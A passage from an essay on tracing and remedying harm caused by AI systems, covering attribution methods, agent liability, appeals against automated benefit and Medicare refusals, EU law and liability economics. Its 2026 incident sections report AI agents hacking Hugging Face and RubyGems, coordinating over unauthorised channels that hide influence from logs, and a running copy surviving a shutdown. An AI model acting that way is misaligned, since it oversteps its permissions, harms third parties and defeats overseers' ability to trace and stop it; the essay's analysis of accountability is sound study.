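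Audita's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the grades treated as correct come from the same theory of cause and duty that Audita uses. A method built on another theory was bound to do worse. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causes the same, about 70% of the findings of fault changed. People therefore still have to choose the standard of conduct, which Audita can then apply consistently.

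The method also needs exact reruns, which require frozen models on controlled machines. Companies that rent a model over the internet seldom have these. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a simpler version identified the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language models, which scored 41% to 51%. The calculation takes about a second for eight possible causes, and the time doubles with each added cause, so thirty would take about seven weeks. All the tests were simulations.

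### From cause to liability

Liability depends on duties, care, contracts and statutes as well as on what contributed to the harm. Du and Chen accept this and offer Audita's findings as evidence for courts and insurers. A court that accepts the 50–50 split for the burst pipe may still find that the boiler company ignored frost warnings while the pump company followed a maintenance schedule that the landlord had approved. The boiler company might then owe everything, or the landlord might owe part of the loss even though neither agent was the landlord's product. In some places the tenant could collect the full 100 from either careless company and leave the two companies to divide the loss.

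If the law requires one particular organisation to pay the tenant first, she can leave it to the companies, which can afford better experts than she can, to work out exactly how much of the harm each of them caused.

Even that first organisation is harder to find when a task passes through agents from several companies. Anita Srinivasan, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from one company that hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third. The law on defective components is based on the assumption that a manufacturer chose its parts in advance, but here an agent chooses them during the task. An operator may not know which agents worked for it. California's AB 316 stops each company from blaming the AI, but it doesn't settle which of them must pay.

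Srinivasan asks for a record at every handoff of which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it was given and what resulted. She also wants a verifiable identity for every agent and a rule for dividing liability. She suggests, for example, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. This would spare victims most of the work of tracing the harm, but a customer who has dealt only with the operator may never have heard of that developer, so a presumption against the operator would usually serve that customer better.

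Some of the technical groundwork exists. NIST, the American standards institute, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for logging what agents do. But as Srinivasan points out, no law yet requires companies to use such tools across a chain.

### What happened in 2026

Two real cases involving OpenAI's agents tested attribution in 2026, one at the AI platform Hugging Face and the other at RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

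| | Hugging Face | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 11 July | 11 May |
| Victim reported an attack | 16 July | 12 May |
| Someone linked it to OpenAI | 20 July | 11 September |
| Who made the link | OpenAI, with help from Hugging Face | Outside researchers |
| Time from start to link | 9 days | 4 months |

Hugging Face knew much about the attack, but according to the programmer Simon Willison, its notice of 16 July described the model behind it as "still not known". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July about different activity on its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff then found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and that it had found an OpenAI server's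 name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

Nine days is quick, but luck played a part, because the alert that led OpenAI to the answer was about something else. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name by itself, but it would still have needed OpenAI to confirm which models were involved, since the main one was an internal research model that nobody outside the company could have recognised.

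Identifying the running copies took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another copy still running. It has since moved the saved versions into restricted storage, so investigators should be able to examine them later. OpenAI is a leading developer and still missed a running copy for six days, so a small operator may have more trouble keeping track of its models.

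The human choices are the least clear part. OpenAI reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' unusual activity, and that the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, staff found a more serious breach of an internal service and took the service offline. Testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

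OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July because OpenAI limited the review to those dates, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day testing resumed, so it leaves out the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, which matter most in judging whether OpenAI was careless. The public knows of those decisions mainly from OpenAI's own account.

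The incident also shows a practical limit of systems like Audita, which can trace only influence that passes through recorded channels. OpenAI's agents had been communicating in ways the company had not authorised. In Du and Chen's simulations, moving 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels hid some of the responsibility but never led Audita to attribute responsibility to an innocent party. Missing some responsibility is better than blaming the innocent, but a victim would still not learn who was responsible.

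A false name can also mislead investigators. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to make clear that the maintainers of a security benchmark had not taken part. An unknown third party had put a program online under the name of a similar benchmark. This detail comes from a personal blog and needs some caution, but signed identifiers would help to prevent this kind of mistake.

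The RubyGems case took far longer to trace. In May, a flood of suspicious packages forced the library to stop accepting new users for several days. In September, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, connected the packages to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists the group's evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or as their author, and the code looked machine-written. The agents had also used similar methods to seek 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki.

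The letters "oai" prove little, since anyone could have typed them to frame OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the similarity to the wiki case the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Without that confirmation, the researchers could have shown only that one unknown party was probably behind both cases. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, and said they were doing benign tasks and retrieving public information.

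The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about the episode. If so, Willison writes, OpenAI either could not find the episode in its own logs or knew about it and kept quiet. Better logs and identifiers could fix the first problem. If the company knew, a legal duty to notify victims would be needed, because logs don't help victims who never hear about the episode.

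Both cases ended with a confirmation from a large developer with a reputation to protect, so they are a poor guide to cases where the operator would deny everything. Nobody can count the attacks that remain untraced. The two cases show that harm by autonomous agents can sometimes be traced, but that in 2026 tracing still depended on chance clues and the developer's cooperation.

### The price of keeping records

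Logs that let people trace harm also let them watch users. The record of the woman's refusal would contain her injury, her income and a stranger's wages. Chan and colleagues recognise that their measures raise privacy questions and could concentrate power in whoever holds the information. As a compromise, agents could carry numbers that work like vehicle number plates. A website could see an agent's number, but a registry would reveal its owner only to a court or an investigator with good reason to ask. The registry would still need protection from thieves and from officials who wanted to look up owners without good reason.

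Storing records would cost the benefits agency little. If each decision needs a megabyte, two million claims a year would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping old models runnable costs much more, as does recording everything an agent reads and does over a long task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such costs favour large companies and may delay useful systems. They reply that lack of trust is the main obstacle to using agents, and that records build trust. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a small firm would still have to pay for the records. It would be fairer to require detailed records only where an agent can do serious damage.

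Harm is hardest to trace when it involves an openly released model. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it without an identifier, and the original developer may never know. At a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026, speakers warned that liability is harder to establish when several parties have modified a model (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). Investigators may still find the operator through a rented server or a payment, as they do with other computer crime, but they cannot count on the developer's logs.

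Restricting such models to make tracing easier would also hurt victims, who need capable tools they can run themselves. Hugging Face ended the July attack with help from an openly released Chinese model, according to the *Wall Street Journal* account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

### A drill with a time limit

Supporters and critics of the condition could settle much of this disagreement with drills. Companies would let agents leave harmless marks on test servers at unannounced times. Outside investigators would have a week to name the responsible organisation, using only the evidence a victim would have. Some cases should involve agents from several companies, openly released models or false labels. Others should be caused by a person or an ordinary fault, to catch investigators who always blame an agent.

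The organisers should count wrong accusations separately from failures to find anyone responsible, because a wrong accusation may badly harm an innocent company. By the 3/n rule, 60 drills without a wrong accusation would show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrong accusations was below about 5%. The organisers should also run half the drills with identifiers and signed logs and half without, to measure how much these help.

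Both sides would have to agree on a pass mark beforehand. The earlier example suggests 80%, although the right figure depends on what care costs and how much harm it prevents. If investigators passed with records that ordinary operators can afford, critics could no longer call the condition a disguised ban. If investigators failed even with good records, supporters would have to choose between keeping such agents away from consequential decisions and paying victims from a fund without establishing who was responsible.

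Companies that keep good records are more likely to volunteer for drills, so some teams should play operators who delete logs, use other companies' names and deny involvement. If investigators usually identify the cooperative companies but rarely identify these teams, attribution works for agencies and established firms but not yet for people who want to hide.

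## Whether people wrongly treated get a remedy

Victims can know who harmed them and still get no remedy. The woman whose benefit claim the system refused knows which agency refused her, but six things must happen before she gets a full remedy. The agency must tell her that a machine made the decision and that she may object, and it must explain the decision well enough for her to find the mistake. She must then complain, and a reviewer must look at the evidence and agree with her. Finally, the agency must grant the claim and compensate her for the loan and the late charges on her rent.

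A right of appeal protects people only if enough of them complete the appeal process. If hardly anyone does, objectors can reasonably ask why an agency should spend months building an appeals office before deploying a system that works well.

### From 10,000 errors to 840 corrections

Suppose that 60% of the 10,000 people whom the system wrongly refuses each year understand that a machine decided and that they may object. Of those, 20% appeal, and 70% of their appeals succeed. With these invented rates, the number of people put right is

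10,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 840

Of 10,000 people wrongly treated, 4,000 never understand that they can object, 4,800 understand but don't appeal, 360 appeal and lose although they are right, and 840 appeal and win. Those 840 may get only their arrears. If the agency pays for loans and late charges only on a separate application, and half of the 840 apply successfully, 420 of the 10,000 receive a full remedy.

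Because the rates are multiplied together, raising any one of them by a tenth of its current value adds the same 84 people. The lowest rate has the most room to rise, and raising it by ten percentage points adds far more people than raising any other rate by the same amount.

| Change | People put right | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840 | |
| 70% understand, instead of 60% | 980 | 140 |
| 30% of those appeal, instead of 20% | 1,260 | 420 |
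| 80% of appeals succeed, instead of 70% | 960 | 120 |

The agency should therefore start by getting more of the wrongly refused to appeal. Urging everyone to appeal would be a poor way to do this, because the system also correctly refuses 390,000 people. If they responded in the same way, the 420 extra corrections would come with 23,400 extra appeals from people who were not entitled to the money. Reviewing those appeals at $50 each would cost about $1.2 million. If reviewers mistakenly upheld 1% of them, at $4,000 each, the total cost would exceed the $1.9 million that the extra corrections are worth.

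A more specific letter would work better. If it named the employer whose wages the system had counted, the woman would see at once that she had never worked there. A man the system had correctly refused would recognise his employer and have less reason to appeal. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with a public agency into learning about it, complying with its demands and coping with the stress. A specific letter reduces the first burden. A short form that requires no documents the agency already holds would reduce the second.

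These rates also affect the comparison between machines and clerks. If appeals correct only 8.4% of errors, clerks who make 20,000 errors a year leave 18,320 people wronged, while a machine that makes 10,000 errors and allows no appeals leaves 10,000. Appeals that correct so few errors are a poor reason to keep the clerks, so supporters of the deployment condition need appeals that correct many more.

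### Refusals of care in American Medicare

The best recent figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover, mostly to older Americans. Doctors often need an insurer's approval before providing expensive care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the ones appealed. They therefore overturned about 9% of all refusals, at least in part.

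The 9% figure does not show what share of the errors appeals corrected, because nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals were wrong. The estimates here assume that every refusal insurers overturned was a mistake and every one they upheld was right. If the unappealed refusals were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, appeals corrected 11.5% of all the mistakes. If only one in ten unappealed refusals was wrong, appeals corrected about half. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which suggests a figure above 11.5%, but the data cannot narrow it further. KFF also cautions that an insurer may overturn a refusal because the doctor has since supplied a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence.

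The share of appealed refusals that insurers overturn varies widely with the type of care. The US health department's inspector general examined June 2024 requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), found that patients and doctors appealed 18% of refusals and insurers overturned 95% of those. According to the American Hospital Association, insurers overturned 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

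| Programme | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals overturned | All refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | About 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, limited services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | About 2% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The federal rule requires insurers to publish percentages like these but not how many people appealed, so a patient cannot work out what share of all refusals an insurer reversed.

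For a patient in a hospital bed, the speed of an appeal matters as much as its result. *ICYMI*, from the nursing home trade body AHCA/NCAL, cites the inspector general's finding that skilled nursing appeals took six days on average and that 17% of patients waited ten days or more. Six days would be very quick for a benefits office, but for these patients it meant a longer hospital stay and a pause in their recovery.

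None of these figures isolates decisions made by machines. The inspector general found that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of the skilled nursing requests, and that insurers overturned 97% of its refusals on appeal. The Medicare Rights Center quotes a report by the health news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. In an earlier STAT series, Ross and Herman describe a patient whose coverage assessments repeatedly cited the algorithm's prediction of her recovery. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth maintains that people made the coverage decisions.

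Testimony published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025) includes a press report that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, while it was using the tool. The timing suggests the tool may have contributed to the rise, but a change in company policy could also explain it. According to AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny*, Senate investigators were unsure whether Humana, another large insurer, used AI to make its decisions, but found the data troubling whether software or people were responsible.

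The Medicare figures are therefore good evidence of how few people appeal, but they reveal little about automated decisions. A federal trial that began in six states in January 2026 may provide better evidence, because it tests AI and similar tools on a defined set of requests in traditional Medicare. Its results would be more useful if the government also had doctors recheck a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

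### Rights to an explanation and a challenge

Many official statements of AI principles would not have given the woman even the right to appeal. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, notes that such principles commonly include accountability, but that this often means audits or impact assessments, and that many contain no provision for remedy. An operator can fully follow principles of this kind without compensating her.

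European law gives her more. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation generally may not use automated processing alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on the third exception, so her safeguards would depend on what the authorising law provides.

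Because of the word "alone", an operator could escape the article by adding a clerk who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A 2025 case concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

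The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change by spring 2026.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even where a human makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person has this right if the operator based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits,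 although a simple name-matching program might not count as AI.

The start date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is not entirely clear. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so on a plain reading the right is already in force. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. An operator could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk and nobody can use Article 86, and courts may have to decide whether that is correct.

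The postponed rules also include the duty to tell people that an operator is using a high-risk system on them. For sixteen months, a person may therefore have a right to ask about an AI system but no right under the act to learn that one was involved. Older systems may be exempt for longer. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, includes a grace period that lets units of a model already on the market stay in use without new obligations as long as its design remains unchanged.

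Article 86 also provides only an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in the GDPR. An explanation would help the woman by revealing the stranger's wages, but she would still need a separate right to have the agency correct its decision.

American lawyers approach the problem through due process, the constitutional rule that government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes away certain interests. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined both protections. She reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. Her proposals included keeping audit trails of the rules behind each decision and requiring hearing officers to explain in detail why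 they relied on a computer's result.

Citron also questioned how courts weigh the cost of a better hearing. If an expert charges $15,000 to examine the agency's software, a court that considers one $4,000 claim at a time will always refuse to pay. But the expert might find a matching fault that caused 3,000 wrongful refusals. If each refusal did $4,500 of harm, the examination would uncover $13.5 million of harm.

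Teachers in Houston brought a case on similar grounds over their school district's plan to use a private company's algorithm to dismiss teachers it rated as ineffective. Chatham House reports that a federal court let the claim proceed in 2017 because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district later settled and abandoned the system. The teachers acted as a group, which let them share legal costs that few could have afforded alone.

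### What human reviewers catch

Most of these rights lead to a person reviewing the machine's decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials be free to override the machine, and some required the human role to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also argued that the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems.

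In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person near an automated system, such as a reviewer, may take the blame for its failure despite having had little control. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was reportedly watching a video, so the blame had some basis, but Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while the car did nearly everything.

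An official who signs 200 refusals a day could be in the same position. If the woman's case reached the newspapers, the agency might discipline that official and leave the matching program running.

Recent experiments mostly support Green. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for those with sound advice, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI. Their scores would probably have fallen much further if they had followed all the bad advice, so they caught many of the errors but not all. The study is a small preprint, and the advice was wrong far more often than a benefits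 reviewer would see.

Two larger experiments looked at bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice, and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates with an AI's recommendations. When the system strongly favoured one racial group, people followed it up to 90% of the time. These results are good evidence that reviewers adopt a machine's bias, but weaker evidence about plain mistakes, because an official can check whether a payroll record belongs to the right person.

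It is also unclear whether reviewers defer more to machines than to people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with civil servants, and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may defer to any decision already made, whether by a person or a machine. If so, human review of clerks' decisions was never as good as people assumed, and is a weaker standard for machines to match.

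### Conditions under which review works

Defenders of human review reply that most of these failures come from badly designed review. Reviewers need the original evidence, because an official who sees only the system's statement that a claimant earns too much cannot discover that the wages belong to someone else. Reviewers also do better if they reach their own view before seeing the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think before accepting it, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. The participants liked these versions less, so an agency that judges its software by staff satisfaction may remove the features that reduce reliance on wrong advice.

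Reviewers need time and authority as well. To spend half an hour on each of the 400,000 refusals, the agency would need about 120 officials. At three minutes each, it would need only 12, which costs less but may leave no time to open the payroll file. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) adds that accountability must stay with someone who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. The Idaho officials who felt unable to question the disability formula lacked both. The paper offers a method for designing such roles, but it tested how people rated the method's results, not whether reviewers caught errors.

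The last condition is testing. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The benefits agency could mix 100 refusals it knows are wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work. If they caught 70, their true detection rate would probably lie between 60% and 78%, and the agency could compare that with the rate under other ways of organising the work. The test would cost little, and an agency that refused to run it would have no good basis for calling its reviewers a safeguard.

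Appeals can catch errors that routine checks miss because the claimant gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the decision. A reviewer reading 40 refusals expects 39 to be right, but a reviewer handling the woman's appeal also reads her statement that she has never worked for the employer named in her file. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage suggest that reviewers will change a decision when someone objects, even if their own company made it.

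The prospect of outside review probably also encourages insurers to reverse wrong refusals. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and on the federal insurance marketplace face no such automatic review. In 2025, the largest Medicaid insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals and the largest marketplace insurers overturned 43%, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested outside review may explain part of the difference. The figures don't prove this, because the patients and services also differ, and UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed refusals in Medicaid without automatic outside review.

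### Correcting everyone with the same fault

Even excellent reviewers can help only people who appeal. Chatham House observes that systems that rely on individual complaints cope better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. At the invented rates, only 252 of the 3,000 people whom the matching step wrongly refused would get their money through appeals. All 3,000 would get it if one successful appeal led the agency to search for the same fault and correct every case. Appeals would still correct 588 of the other 7,000 errors, bringing the total to 3,588, more than four times the 840 corrected by appeals alone.

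Appeals reveal a shared fault only if somebody notices the pattern. Ten reviewers might each correct 25 mismatched payroll records in a year and regard them as isolated slips. The agency would have to record the cause of every reversal in a searchable form and make one person responsible for looking for patterns. A rare fault may never lead to a reversal. If it affected 20 people, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them won an appeal, so the agency would also need to check decisions at random.

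Automatic correction also has risks. The agency's search might find 5,000 claims with a doubtful payroll match, of which 2,000 should have been refused anyway for another reason. The agency cannot pay all 5,000 without reviewing them, and that takes time. It could pay the clearest cases first and tell the other claimants that it is reviewing their claims. For the thousands of errors with no common cause, such as a mistyped rent figure, individual appeals remain the main way to get a correction.

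Critics of the deployment condition may find automatic correction more attractive than an appeals office, because an agency with good records can find every claim that a faulty line of code affected. Errors by clerks who misread a rule are harder to find because they are scattered through paper files. Australia eventually refunded Robodebt's victims in bulk, but only after years of individual disputes.

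### Funds that pay without finding anyone to blame

Under a no-fault fund, people receive compensation for certain harms without proving that anyone was careless. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return people there generally cannot sue for compensatory damages for those injuries. The United States set up a narrower programme for vaccine injuries in the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. If an injury is on an official list and begins within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it.

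A similar fund could pay people harmed by autonomous systems. In the benefits example, 10,000 wrong refusals at $4,500 each come to $45 million a year. A charge of $22.50 per decision would cover that, excluding administrative costs. A fund would be especially useful when investigators cannot trace an AI agent, because victims would not have to wait for them. Victims would also avoid the expense of proving a fault in someone else's software.

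She would still have to prove that the system had harmed her. A fund suits vaccine injuries because patients know they had an injection and doctors can see the injury. A wrong refusal is harder to recognise. If only 60% of victims understand what happened and 20% of those apply, even a generous fund pays at most 1,200 of the 10,000 victims.

A fund also weakens the incentive to take care unless each operator's charge reflects its record. Suppose 100 agencies of equal size share the cost. If one of them halves its errors, the fund saves $22.5 million a year, but that agency's charge falls by only $225,000. The agency would lose money on an improvement that cost $1 million, even though the public would save far more than that. The fund could charge each agency for its own errors, but it would then need to identify which agency's system had caused each one.

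Remedy without attribution can therefore make up for a loss that is over, such as $6,000 of belongings ruined by a burst pipe, but it cannot reverse a decision that is still in force. The fund could send the woman $4,000 in arrears, but the agency would go on refusing her $800 every month until someone traced the error and corrected it. A fund works best as a supplement to attribution, paying victims quickly while investigators look for the cause and then recovering the money from whoever is responsible.

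### Measuring how many errors are put right

Settling the disagreement over remedies requires knowing what share of wrong decisions operators correct and how long the corrections take. Hardly any operator publishes either figure. Neither can be worked out from the number of appeals, because some people who are wrongly treated never appeal, so auditors would have to find the errors themselves.

Officials could measure how many wrongly refused claimants get a remedy, and how soon, without leaving anyone in hardship for the sake of a study. A year after the decisions, they would recheck 4,000 of the agency's refusals, drawn at random, without seeing the system's answers. They would expect to find about 100 errors. They would then look up how many of those the agency had already corrected, and when, and pay the rest at once. At half an hour a claim, this would take one official about fourteen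 months.

If the agency had corrected 8 of the 100, the true share would probably lie between 4% and 15%. That would be strong evidence that its right of appeal was not working, regardless of what the law provided. If it had corrected 80, objectors could fairly say that the agency met the remedy part of the condition and that further safeguards would add little. Auditors should run the same check on clerks' decisions, to see whether people have less remedy under the machine than before.

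The time matters because a late correction repairs less of the harm. If the agency had found the woman's mismatch within a month, she would have missed one payment of $800 and might not have needed the loan. Auditors should report the share of errors corrected within 30 days, six months and a year, and count a claim as corrected only when the money has reached the claimant's account.

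## Harms that no remedy can undo

Benefits that arrive a year late can still be paid in full, with interest, but nothing can bring back a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, and no company could pay for the damage if its AI agents attacked a country's hospitals and shut them down. How the deployment condition applies to such harms depends on what "remedy" means.

### Undone or paid for

If a remedy had to undo the harm, requiring one would rule out driverless cars, however safe they were. It would also rule out surgery, vaccines and airliners, which no society holds to that standard.

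If compensation counts as a sufficient remedy, the condition permits too much. American transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a road improvement is worth its cost. Suppose a company can earn $20 billion a year from a system that has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Compensation for those deaths at that rate would cost $13 billion, which the company could afford, so the system would meet the condition.

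The $13 million figure also reflects how much money people accept for taking small risks. Someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,300 is not offering to die for $13 million. Medicine and transport therefore don't rely on payment alone. Patients usually consent to an operation and stand to benefit from it, regulators limit the risk to airline passengers beforehand, and investigators explain a crash to the families.

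This suggests a reading of the condition between the two extremes. After a death, the operator owes the family an explanation and compensation, and must correct the system. Because these cannot restore the life, the operator must also show before deployment that it has reduced the risk enough for the benefit to justify what remains. On this reading, a driverless car that is much safer than human drivers can meet the condition. But this assumes that the operator can pay and that a court will still exist to enforce payment.

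### Companies that cannot pay

Economists call people or companies judgment-proof if they cannot fully pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

In the earlier incentive example, a precaution costing 40 halved a 10% chance of losing 1,000, so it was worth 50 to society. A company with assets of 500 can lose only 500, so halving the risk is worth only 25 to it, and it won't spend 40. Doubling the damages to 2,000 makes no difference, because the company still can't lose more than 500. It would buy the precaution only if its assets were above 800.

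Shavell finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. If a court would accept the precaution as proper care, the company will spend 40 on it to escape liability, since it would otherwise expect to lose 50. But a company with assets of 300 would skip the precaution, because it would expect to lose only 30.

Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage, and gives the cost and effect of three sets of safety measures. The expected costs in the last two columns follow from his figures.

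| Safety measures | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures. Under a negligence rule, it would choose the advanced ones if they satisfied the court, because paying $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than an expected $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures. But the incentive is too weak on his figures, because a developer that counted only money would not pay $200 million to avoid an expected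 cost of $60 million.

A developer that already expects to be ruined may take even greater risks. Ramakrishnan points out that between an accident and the judgment, the developer has a reason to try something dangerous but profitable, because it might earn enough to survive and has little left to lose.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the largest developers can pay for many ordinary harms, but a major incident could exceed their resources. A start-up with a powerful agent might be unable to pay for the damage from a single attack on a hospital.

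### Paying afterwards or regulating beforehand

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and safety rules before one. Liability works better if companies understand the risks better than regulators do. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when something has gone wrong. Regulation works better if companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or if their victims would probably never sue.

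For the benefits agency, the last consideration matters most, because few of the people it wrongly refuses ever challenge it. That is a case for rules in advance, even though the agency can pay and each loss is modest. For the developer of a powerful model, the considerations conflict. The developer knows much more about the model than any regulator, which favours liability, but it could not pay for a catastrophe.

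Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. That seems right for AI too, but most of the disagreement is about how much liability can do before regulators have to take over.

### What insurers will cover

Requiring companies with few assets to buy insurance is one way to make liability effective for them. An insurer that might have to pay $1 billion has a reason to check how safe the company is and to charge more if it is careless. The insurance might have to be mandatory because a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

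Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can also lead companies to take less care. In one example, an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. AI insurers can observe some kinds of care, because they often test a model in simulations before they cover it, but they can't as easily observe whether staff will take an alert seriously at night.

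People who have studied insurance against cyberattacks disagree about how much insurers improve safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making precautions such as multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same market. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews cases on both sides. Some insurers have paid for safety research and enforced their own safety codes, while others have underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

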